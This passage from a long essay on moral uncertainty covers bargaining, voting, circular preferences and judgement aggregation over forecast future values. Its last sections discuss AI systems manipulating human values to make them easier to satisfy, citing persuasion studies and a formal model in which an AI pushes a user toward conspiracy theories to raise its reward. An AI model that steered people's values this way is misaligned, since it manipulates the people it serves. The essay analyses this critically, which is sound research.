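The disagreement point, meaning the outcome if the parties fail to agree, is a more serious difficulty. In a labour dispute it might be a strike, but predicted societies never meet, so there is no fact about what it would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that it is equally unclear for moral theories and suggest several candidates, which give different answers in version B.

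| If there is no agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Every cluster gets its lowest score | 44% wild, 9% mixed, 47% settled |
| The land stays wild, as it is now | Wild |
| A lottery picks one cluster's favourite, with the shares as chances | 45% wild, 15% mixed, 40% settled |

Under the second rule, the starting point is already the option that scores highest in cluster 1, and that cluster can veto any change. Under the third, no option is better than the lottery for all three clusters, so the lottery remains in place. A government has some reason to start from the lowest scores, since that gives no cluster a privileged position.

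Even then, an unpopular option can distort the result. Suppose we add the reservoir again, which scores −20 in cluster 1 and 0 in the others. Cluster 1's disagreement score falls to −20, so almost any landscape now counts as a large gain for that cluster, and the best lottery becomes 86% settled and 14% mixed. A good remedy, from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, is to ignore options that score lower in every cluster than some other option when finding the lowest scores. The mixed landscape scores higher than the reservoir in all three clusters, so this rule excludes the reservoir.

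Decisions that belong together are harder to handle. In one example, Jenny gives equal credence to two moral theories and must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Under the first theory, reducing extinction risk matters most, and killing the one is slightly better than letting the two die. Under the second, not killing matters most, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. If she treats the choices separately, maximizing the Nash product means tossing a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction. This outcome scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories.

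A government should therefore bargain over the land together with related matters, such as housing and transport. But nobody can bargain over everything at once, and there is no natural limit on which matters to include. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising an average of suitably normalised scores. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open which method is better.

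### A parliament that votes by lottery

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A person unsure about morality imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility, then does what the parliament would decide. Splitting a theory into near-identical variants makes no difference, because the same number of delegates still vote the same way.

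Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Delegates can make deals before the vote. Even a delegation with a large majority has a reason to bargain, because every vote it fails to win leaves some chance of an outcome it may hate.

The land example shows when a deal is possible. If every delegate votes for their own cluster's favourite, the lottery has a 45% chance of choosing wild, 15% of choosing mixed and 40% of choosing settled.

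| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, no deal | 5.4 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Version A, all vote for mixed | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Version B, no deal | 4.65 | 4.15 | 2.3 |
| Version B, all vote for mixed | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In version A, every cluster gains by agreeing on the mixed landscape. In version B, both large clusters would rather take their chances.

Strength of feeling can affect the outcome even if nobody compares it across theories. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in theories that permit the pie, 50% in those that permit the linguine and only 30% in those that permit the curry. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it. They reach this result by judgement, since the example has no scores from which to calculate it.

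A lottery sometimes selects an option almost nobody wants. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates in an imaginary parliament can believe a lottery will decide, while the person actually adopts the option with the most votes. The delegates still have a reason to compromise, and fringe options never win. This works in version A, where everyone votes for the mixed landscape. In version B there is no compromise, so wild land wins with 45% of the votes, although the other 55% rank it last. This method protects minorities only if there is a compromise for them to join. When there isn't, a government that wants to protect them should let the lottery decide.

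Newberry and Ord would also accept some compromises that fail the coin-toss test. They describe two options, each excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other, and find it intuitive that almost any option that is reasonably good on both theories would be more appropriate. But if barely acceptable outcomes are bad enough that they must be avoided, scores based on gambles should already reflect this, and the compromise would beat the toss. If it still loses, both theories rank the toss higher, so delegates who cared about their expected scores would not vote for the compromise under Newberry and Ord's own rule.

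Yudkowsky worries instead that a requirement to compromise would be almost impossible to remove if people had to compromise on how to remove it. He would like people to have to compromise when they write rules, but not when they write the rules for making rules, which include that requirement. A government can meet this objection by using a parliament for one decision at a time and leaving its successors free to choose another method.

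### Dividing the land

Sometimes each group can receive a share of the resources. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor who has 60% confidence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours the long-term future. On one proposal, she splits her donations between the two causes in the same proportions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, but that no previous account of moral uncertainty supports doing so. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) also lets the theories bargain with the resources they receive.

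The Nash product comes close to supporting such a split. But if, under each theory, every dollar adds the same value, dividing the money 60-40 scores exactly the same as tossing a weighted coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

Whether dividing the land works depends on how people value shares of different sizes. Suppose the government divides it into a wild half and a settled half, unlike the mixed landscape, where villages are scattered among the reserves. If people value every hectare equally, both large clusters score the division 5, the same as a coin toss. If the first hectares matter most, so that the score is 10 times the square root of the share, both score it 7.1 and the division passes the test. If people want one large unbroken area, so that the score is 10 times the square of the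 share, both score it 2.5 and it fails.

Forethought finds the same pattern at a much larger scale. If people with ordinary moral views took the Milky Way and total utilitarians took all the other galaxies within reach, both might get almost everything they wanted. People can also share resources by creating something both sides value, such as beings who are both blissful and wise. But gains from trade are likely to be small when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing and value each extra unit as much as the last. Having similar values can even reduce these gains. For example, two groups who worship different gods, and agree that nobody can worship both, have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

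Threats can also ruin a bargain. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. Predicted societies can't threaten each other, because they never meet. But threats could enter the calculation if the government set the disagreement point by simulating what hostile societies would do to each other without an agreement. This is another reason to start from each cluster's lowest score for the available landscapes.

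The predicted futures also can't all happen, so at most one share will reach the people it was meant for. If cluster 1's future comes about, the settled half will have been set aside for people who never existed. Division is therefore more like insurance than trade. It makes sense if the government would rather guarantee a moderate result than risk a total loss, and if the unwanted half still has some use.

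### Keeping the options open

Another response is Yudkowsky's advice to keep acceptable paths open when there are several attractors. If different starting procedures would settle into different end states, each best by its own standard, he doesn't mind which one comes about as long as it is a nice place to live.

To apply this, the government must decide what counts as good enough and which choices it can reverse. Suppose a score of 6 is enough, and that villages can grow into towns but built-up land never becomes wild again. In version A, leaving the land wild keeps a score of 10 possible for every cluster, and the mixed landscape keeps at least 6 possible. In version B, the mixed landscape limits cluster 1 to a score of 1, so only leaving the land wild keeps a good enough score possible for every cluster. Settling the land now would rule out a good enough score for cluster 1 in both versions.

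However, keeping options open favours some groups over others. While the government waits, cluster 1 keeps the landscape it likes best and people who need homes go without. Forethought also points out that a majority can close off options by banning activities that only others value, so a government that wants to keep those options open may have to protect the activities by law.

The best reply is that the wait need not be long. In the bifurcation example, the two directions are almost equally likely at the start. Once society is a fifth of the way to either outcome, with a leaning of 0.2, the chance that it will continue in the same direction is more than 99%. The government could keep the land wild until the leaning was clearly larger than the random pushes, and then decide. This assumes that r stays the same. If a new technology or a change of politics made r negative, the leaning would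 fade, and a government that had already built towns on the land could not bring the wilderness back.

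## When the predicted values contradict themselves

So far, people in each predicted future have had consistent views about the land. Averaging needs a utility function from every future and voting needs a ranking, but a real society might have neither. Suppose people in one future prefer the wild landscape to the mixed one, the mixed one to the settled one, and the settled one to the wild one. These preferences are a case of muddle, like the diner's circular tastes in pizza toppings.

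Such circles can arise in ordinary ways. A society that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. One person can have them too. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when she tastes no difference. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. People might similarly welcome each new village because it provides homes and hardly changes the view, but still prefer the empty land to a hundred villages.

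### Paying to go in a circle

The usual argument that circular preferences are irrational is that someone who has them will pay for what she already owns. Gustafsson imagines a dean in 1955 who can offer a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the title improves for a small loss of salary. But she prefers assistant to full, because the difference in salary is large. The dean starts with the full professorship and charges her $20 for each swap she wants. After three swaps she has her first offer back and is $60 poorer, which makes her what philosophers call a money pump.

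She could avoid this if she knew about all the swaps in advance. She would see that a second swap leads to a third, so she would stop after the first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a series of offers that works even on someone who plans ahead. Suppose a government adopts the circular preferences above and owns wild land. A developer announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

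1. Pay a small fee and keep the land wild.
2. If the government refuses, exchange the wild land for mixed land.
3. If it refuses again, exchange the wild land for settled land.

The government reasons backwards from the third offer, which it would accept because it prefers settled land to wild. The second offer is therefore a choice between mixed and settled land, and the government would choose mixed. The first offer is then a choice between mixed land and wild land minus the fee, so the government pays the fee, although it could have kept the land wild for nothing. If its preferences stay the same despite a one-cent difference at every step, it can lose more than a million dollars over a longer series of offers.

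The government could still escape by resolving to refuse all three offers and sticking to that plan. But when the third offer came, it would have to turn down land it preferred. Gustafsson argues that sticking to a plan doesn't solve the problem. His argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the chooser can still obtain, not on earlier plans or missed opportunities.

Mongin (2012) writes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both steps of the money pump argument, the one from circular preferences to exploitation and the one from exploitation to irrationality.

 

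Mongin adds that the argument covers only circular preferences, so it doesn't apply to someone who prefers wild land to mixed and mixed to settled but has no preference between wild and settled.

Even with a sound argument, a forecaster could conclude only that at least one of the three preferences should be dropped. She still wouldn't know which one, and what happens to the land can depend on that choice.

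### Values that may be beyond repair

In *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) doubts that contradictory values can always be repaired. He accepts that enough changes can make any value system coherent, but asks whether every coherent version of human values might sacrifice something central to them.

Häggström first imagines a future in which everyone lies in bed on life support while electrodes keep them in the greatest pleasure their brains allow. He thinks nearly everyone would reject this future because it leaves nothing to strive for. So people want a future, F1, that lacks something they can strive for. F2 is the same except that they have that thing. F2 must be better than F1, or the thing would not have been worth striving for. By the same reasoning, a third future, F3, is better than F2, and the series may soon lead back to the beds and electrodes.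 If so, Häggström says, no future will be good enough for us, and even a superintelligence would have nothing acceptable to offer.

His series is another circle, in which each future is better than the one before and the first is better than the last. The doubtful step is from F1 to F2. F2 isn't better in every respect, because people who value striving lose something when they get what they were striving for. A commenter on his post replied that what is good for us may be a whole sequence of choosing a goal, working towards it, overcoming unexpected obstacles, and reflecting on how we have grown. A world that keeps offering such sequences can be better than both F1 and the electrodes. The commenter admitted that this makes the theory of a good life more complicated, and so harder to give to an AI without it finding some perverse way to comply.

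Häggström's conclusion also doesn't follow from the circle alone. If every future in the series is worse than some other, none is best, but all may still be very good. People whose preferences form this circle could prefer every future in it to famine or war. A government that avoided famine and war would be acting on the consistent part of their values, whichever future in the series it then chose.

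Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2004 that the search might fail. In answer to a question about how his procedure forces people's volitions to cohere, he wrote that it doesn't, and that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. He would let the designers try more than one plausible definition of what humanity wants, including two different orders of evaluation. But they should try only a few, look only for coherence, and accept an adequate result without searching for the most coherent one. A "Last Judge" should then check that the answer makes sense.

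The final check matters because coherent values can still be bad. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* makes this point about processes that end when a morality approves of itself. The starting values influence where such a process stops, but the test for stopping doesn't include them, so a process that goes wrong can end in values that are stable, coherent and nasty.

### Repairing before or after combining

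Suppose there are three equally likely futures. People in the first have the circular preferences described above. People in the second rank the landscapes settled, mixed, wild, and people in the third rank them wild, settled, mixed. The government can count the pairwise preferences from all three futures as they are, or it can first make the circular ones consistent by dropping one and ranking the landscapes by the other two.

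| First future | Wild or mixed | Mixed or settled | Wild or settled | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left circular | Wild, 2–1 | Settled, 2–1 | Settled, 2–1 | Settled |
| Drops "settled over wild" | Wild, 2–1 | Settled, 2–1 | Wild, 2–1 | Wild |
| Drops "wild over mixed" | Mixed, 2–1 | Settled, 2–1 | Settled, 2–1 | Settled |
| Drops "mixed over settled" | Wild, 2–1 | Settled, 3–0 | Settled, 2–1 | Settled |

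If the government counts first, the land gets settled and there is no circle left to repair. If it repairs first and drops the preference for settled over wild land, the land stays wild.

Dropping the weakest preference removes the contradiction but can override what most people in a society prefer. Suppose the first society's preferences are circular because its members disagree, with 65% preferring wild land to mixed, 75% mixed to settled, and 60% settled to wild. The last majority is the weakest, so the government drops it and leaves the land wild. It has then counted the whole society as preferring wild land to settled, although 60% of its people prefer the opposite. If the government instead pooled the people of all three futures, and the three societies were equally large and the other two each unanimous, settled land would beat wild by 53% to 47% and mixed by 75% to 25%.

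Repairing first makes more sense when the forecaster has evidence about which preference people would give up once somebody pointed out the circle. Without such evidence, she can avoid guessing which preference was the mistake by dividing the first future's vote equally among the three possible repairs. Settled land then beats wild by 56% to 44%.

The example also shows a gap in Yudkowsky's allowance for two orders of evaluation. He doesn't say which orders he has in mind, but if a designer tried these two, both could give a clear answer. A rule that accepts the first coherent result would then let the designer decide what happens to the land by choosing which order to try first.

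### Consistent judgements that conflict when combined

Making the values in each predicted future consistent doesn't guarantee that the combined result will be consistent. Majority voting can produce circular rankings, and it can also produce contradictions among moral judgements that people connect by logic. Suppose people in all three futures think the law should protect the land if and only if both the landscape is worth preserving for its own sake (p) and the state may stop people from settling where they like (q).

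| | Worth preserving (p) | State may restrict (q) | Protect the land (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Future 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each future is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for protecting the land and rejects protecting it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it is an instance of a general impossibility. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent judgements, give each judge equal influence, treat every proposition by the same rule, and always return a complete and consistent set. Their *Aggregating Sets of Judgments: Two Impossibility Results Compared* (2004) compares this theorem with Arrow's and another result about preferences.

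The dilemma can't arise if the forecaster can order the futures so that, for every proposition, the futures where people accept it are all on one side of those where people reject it. With an odd number of equally weighted futures, the majority view on every proposition then matches the view in the middle future. No such order exists here, because the only future where people want protection would have to be at one end, which puts either the two futures where people accept p or the two where they accept q at opposite ends.

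The government can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which protects the land, or vote on the conclusion alone, which leaves it unprotected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that courts face the same choice when a defendant is liable only if two conditions hold.

Voting on premises gives the government reasons it can apply to the next case, such as a lake that nobody wants to settle. But it can override a unanimous conclusion. Suppose protecting the land also required a third premise, that living people may bind their successors, and people in each of the three futures rejected a different premise. Each premise would win by two to one, so the law would protect the land even though people in all three futures opposed protecting it.

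The result also depends on which propositions count as premises, and the theory of judgement aggregation doesn't require a distinction between premises and conclusions. If the government voted on p and on protection itself, it would have to conclude that the state may not restrict settlement, although people in two of the three futures think it may.

The better choice depends on why the government defers to future people. If it defers because they must live with the result, it should give more weight to their conclusions. If it defers because they may know better, the choice between the two methods is closer. Suppose people in each future independently have a 70% chance of judging each premise correctly. When both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion 61% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 49% of the time. When only one is true, the figures are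 83% and 89%, although a vote on the conclusion can be right even when the voters have misjudged the premises.

### Gaps in a ranking

A forecaster can represent a value system in a way that leaves some questions open, instead of repairing it. One method gives a society a set of utility functions and counts it as preferring one option to another only if every function scores the first option higher. Suppose one function scores wild, mixed and settled land 10, 6 and 0, and the other scores them 4, 6 and 5. The society prefers mixed to settled land but has no definite preference between wild land and either of the others.

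This is different from indifference. If a footpath added half a point to both of the wild land's scores, the society would prefer the improved land to the same land without the path, but it still couldn't rank the improved land against the mixed land. A society that had been indifferent between the wild and mixed land would now prefer the wild land with the path.

Such a society can still contribute to an average. Suppose an equally likely second society scores wild land 0, mixed land 6 and settled land 10 on the same scale. Averaging its scores with each of the first society's functions gives 5, 6 and 5, or 2, 6 and 7.5. Mixed land scores higher than wild land in both averages, so the government can rule out wild land. It can't choose between mixed and settled land, because each scores higher than the other in one of the averages.

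This method can't represent circular preferences. If every function in the set scores wild above mixed and mixed above settled, every function also scores wild above settled. A forecaster could put all three repairs of the circular society into one set, but the repairs disagree about every pair of landscapes, so the set would give the society no preferences among the three. If all the repairs rank a reservoir last, though, the set would still rule out flooding the land. It would therefore preserve the consistent part of the society's values, which a reply to Häggström must do.

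Gustafsson claims there is a compelling money-pump argument against gaps too. For example, a government that has wild land with a footpath may exchange it for mixed land, since it ranks neither above the other. It may then exchange the mixed land for wild land without a footpath for the same reason, and end up worse off than it began. Its preferences permit these exchanges but don't require them. It could adopt a rule against accepting anything worse than what it has already given up, but this conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still available matter.

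### Preferences in degrees

Fuzzy social choice theory replaces yes-or-no preferences with grades from 0 to 1. A grade of 0.65 for wild over mixed land means that people hold this preference to that degree. The theory then needs a new version of the rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. Two common versions are:

strict: grade(X over Z) ≥ the smaller of grade(X over Y) and grade(Y over Z)

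loose: grade(X over Z) ≥ grade(X over Y) + grade(Y over Z) − 1

The majority shares in the divided society, 65%, 75% and 60%, can be used as grades. Wild over mixed has a grade of 0.65 and mixed over settled has 0.75, so wild over settled must have at least 0.65 under the strict rule but only 0.40 under the loose one. Its actual grade is 0.40, because 60% prefer settled to wild, so this society satisfies the loose rule and fails the strict one. A circle in which all three preferences have a grade of 1 fails both. If the three grades are equal, a circle satisfies the loose rule only when they are at most two-thirds.

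Arrow's theorem still holds under the strict rule but not under the loose one. Under the loose rule, a government can average the grades. If every future satisfies the inequality, the average does too, because one can add up the inequalities and divide by their number. The average also respects unanimity, compares two options using only their grades, and gives no single future total control. Conal Duddy, Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins proved in 2011, for a large family of such rules, that dictatorship is unavoidable exactly when two positive grades, however small, always guarantee a positive third. The strict rule meets this condition, but the loose rule does not, because two grades of 0.5 don't guarantee a positive third.

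The escape is less useful than it sounds because the government still has to turn the grades into a decision. In the divided society, each landscape still loses to another by a majority. If the government chooses the landscape with the highest average grade, mixed land wins with 0.55, ahead of wild at 0.525 and settled at 0.425. These averages are the earlier Borda scores divided by 200, so choosing by them has the Borda count's faults. Averaging also assumes that a grade of 0.7 means the same in every society, which is another form of the common-scale problem.

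The original proposal used "fuzzy" to mean imprecise, not in this theory's technical sense. The 45% in the land example is the probability of a future, whereas a grade of 0.45 would describe a half-hearted preference within a future, even if that future were certain.

### When people differ about facts as well

Predicted societies may disagree about facts as well as values, just as Maura and Noni disagreed about what kind of film *Washington* was. Suppose the government could dig a canal that would either enlarge a marsh or dry it out. In one future, people love marshes, score a larger marsh 5 and a dry one −5, and think there is an 80% chance that the canal will enlarge it. In another, equally likely future, people want farmland, score the two outcomes the opposite way, and think there is an 80% chance that the canal will dry the marsh out. If digging the canal also takes 1 point from everyone,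 people in both futures expect a net gain of 2 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 − 1).

If the government averages beliefs and values separately, it gets a 50% chance of each outcome and a score of 0 for both. The canal is then worth −1, and the government rejects a project that people in both futures support.

The two methods differ because an average of products is not the product of the averages. For the larger marsh, probability times score is 4 in the first future and −1 in the second, an average of 1.5. The average probability times the average score is 0, which is 1.5 lower. The same calculation for the dry marsh is also 1.5 lower, which accounts for the full difference of 3 points. The two methods would give the same result if the two societies shared either their beliefs or their values.

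Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the conflict is general. No procedure can at once combine beliefs separately from values, keep any probability that everyone accepts, always respect unanimous preferences between policies, and avoid letting one member's values decide everything. In a related result from 1995, Mongin proved that if beliefs and values both vary enough, a group that maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must follow a single member.

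Mongin also argued that overriding this kind of agreement, which he called spurious unanimity, need not worry us too much, because people in the two futures support the canal for incompatible reasons and at least one side will be disappointed. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that the impossibility disappears if the group must respect unanimity only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group must then average beliefs and values separately.

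A government deciding today has a simpler remedy, because it can ask its engineers about the canal instead of averaging future people's beliefs. If the engineers put the chance of a dry marsh at 90%, the canal is worth −4 to the marsh lovers and 4 to the farmers before costs. The apparent agreement is then replaced by a conflict of values, which the government can handle like any other.

To do this, the forecaster must predict how people will score outcomes as well as policies, but most opinion surveys are about policies. Some attitudes may also be hard to separate into beliefs and values. If people protect the marsh because they believe their ancestors live in it, a government that set this belief aside would have to guess how much they would care about the marsh if they didn't hold it.

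## When the choice changes the values it was based on

Children may come to love what they grow up with, whether that is a wilderness or a new town. If so, the government in the land example needs a separate forecast of future values for each policy, because the policy it chooses helps determine which values people will hold.

### Policies that people would later endorse

Let F(a) be the value forecast if the government adopts policy a. The government applies its combining rule, whether an average or a vote, to F(a) and sees which option wins. The policy is self-consistent if it wins under its own forecast:

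Combine(F(a)) = a

Here are two invented cases in which the government must either leave the land wild or settle it. The scores are averages over each forecast.

| Case | Policy adopted | Later score for wild | Later score for settled | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Wild | 8 | 3 | Wild |
| Habit | Settled | 2 | 9 | Settled |
| Regret | Wild | 4 | 7 | Settled |
| Regret | Settled | 6 | 3 | Wild |

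In the habit case, people come to like whatever they grow up with, so both policies are self-consistent and the test doesn't help the government choose between them. In the regret case, people mostly notice what they lack. Those who inherit wild land want homes, and those who inherit towns want forest, so neither policy is self-consistent.

Better forecasting wouldn't help in either case, since the table already assumes perfect forecasts. In 2004, Yudkowsky noted this loop in coherent extrapolated volition, whose output would be a major force shaping the future it was meant to extrapolate. He said he was still working out an order of evaluation that would prevent an infinite recursion.

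The loop does no harm when the decision has little effect on values. In version A of the land example, the mixed landscape keeps the highest average even if the clusters' shares change a good deal. If no policy could change the shares by more than that, the mixed landscape would be the only self-consistent choice.

### Stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same kind of loop in machine learning. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, a model is called performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes its own use produces.

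Some problems have no stable model. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Repeatedly refitting the model to the latest outcomes makes its predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, as in the regret case.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges on a single stable model if

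ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the outcomes shift when the model changes, γ is the least curvature of the loss (the penalty for errors), and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared errors, γ and β are equal, so outcomes must shift by less than the model does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that convergence has no guarantee if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

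A stable point can exist even when refitting doesn't find it. One exists if the possible models form a bounded range without gaps, the loss is continuous and convex (bowl-shaped or flat), and small changes to the model never cause sudden jumps in the outcomes. A government meets the first of these conditions if it can leave any share of the land wild, rather than choosing between only two options. Suppose it leaves x% wild, sees what share people then want on average, adopts that share, and repeats. Three invented responses give different results, with all shares kept between 0 and 100%.

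| Share people want | Self-consistent shares | Adjustment starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 + 0.5x | 40% | 45, 42.5, 41.3, … towards 40 |
| −20 + 1.5x | 0%, 40%, 100% | 55, 62.5, 73.8, 90.6, 100 |
| 100 − 1.5x | 40% | 25, 62.5, 6.3, 90.6, 0, 100, 0, … |

Only the first response meets the condition for convergence. The second is a stronger form of the habit case, where a small lead for wild land grows until no settled land is left. Under the third, people would be content with 40%, but each adjustment overshoots it by more than the last.

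The comparison with machine learning is limited because Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model brings about the same outcomes every time someone uses it. A society's response to a choice depends on what happened earlier, and a government can't turn a town back into old forest to see how opinion responds. It would have to work out each adjustment on paper, using a new forecast of a century of cultural change.

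A prediction can also be stable without being good. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, predictions slightly change the bias of a coin. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of heads, plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable, because the chance of heads is then exactly 75%. But a prediction of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggeration lowers the error because it makes the coin more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable choice can even be the worst one by the model's own measure of error.

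### Making people easy to satisfy

A powerful AI that tried to satisfy human values could gain in the same way, by changing the values. Dearnaley points out that the AI's own goal, to satisfy whatever people value, would stay the same when their values changed. The common argument that an AI will protect a fixed goal, since changing it would make the AI less likely to achieve it, therefore offers no protection here. He compares the AI's goal to that of wearing the latest fashions, which someone can keep while replacing everything in the wardrobe. Someone who could also set the fashions would have a reason to choose cheap ones, just as the AI would have a reason to make people's values easier to satisfy.

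Suppose the government can leave the land wild, settle it, or run a campaign that persuades people not to care about land at all. The people living under these policies would give them average scores of 7, 9 and 10, respectively. The campaign scores highest because people who don't care about land are the easiest to satisfy. It is also self-consistent, because the people it persuaded would approve of it. Choosing the self-consistent policy with the most satisfied population would therefore select the campaign, which makes the problem worse.

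How much this matters in practice depends on how far an AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each human group shifted agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI shifted it.

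| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the topics and competed for cash prizes. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a separate test with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

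The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

A change of opinion about a policy isn't necessarily a change of values. Someone who hears new facts about a proposal may come to support it because of values they already held. Changes of opinion also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between an AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes,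 but the worst way to get them to sign a petition.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is more relevant to the question. Its moral chatbot shifted people's moral judgements by about 9% in the direction it argued for, and the shift was about 16% two weeks later, compared with −2% and 3% for a neutral chatbot. But the comparison used only about 50 people, and the later difference was barely significant, so it needs repeating with a larger group.

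These experiments show that today's AI can change people's opinions in a single conversation. They don't show that it can give a society new values, or test what would happen if most people talked to the same few systems every day for decades, which is closer to what worries Dearnaley.

### Eight ways to judge a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem with a formal model. The usual model of an AI's task has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one reward function that scores each step. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The AI's total reward is

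U = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and aₜ is the AI's action. The formula leaves open which θ should judge each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he scores this −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further conspiracy theories 100. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, the first two steps cancel out and the AI's total reward is positive from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two possible sets of values, where the AI can change the first into the second but not back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

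Bob resembles the people in the habit case, and Derek those in the regret case. Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points per step by his new values.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have.

| Objective | Which values judge each step | Main weakness |
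|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | Ignores what earlier selves wanted |
| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | Can stop people changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the AI | Can't improve on that development, and may still influence people badly |
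| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current values, looking one step ahead | Misses later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the values the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

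They compare the first objective to that of systems that recommend online content, which often maximise clicks as they happen. They compare the second to training on human feedback, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when flattery may already have affected them. They class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

All eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. The simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each action changes it. A real AI would have to learn these, which would make its task harder.

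The model can't distinguish manipulation from education either. Suppose the AI gives Bob difficult music instead of conspiracy theories, and he dislikes it until he acquires the taste. The numbers could be the same, though many people would welcome this change. The AI's designers have to use criteria outside the model to tell the two apart.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe the changing values of a group. In the habit case, ParetoUD forbids settlement if the land is wild and inaction would leave it wild, because people raised beside the wilderness would score settlement 3 instead of 8. If the land were already settled, the same rule would keep it settled.

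### Taking out the influence

One remedy is to forecast the values people would hold if the AI or the government didn't influence them. This is the idea behind the natural shifts reward. Dearnaley sees its appeal and compares the problem to steering by a magnetic compass in a vehicle with its own strong magnetic field.

It is hard to say what the world would be like without the influence. A world that had banned AI would probably be more cautious than ours in other ways too. A world where AI existed but affected nobody's values is hard to imagine, since even simple chess programs have changed how people think about chess. The government in the land example has no neutral policy, because leaving the land wild also shapes the people who grow up near it.

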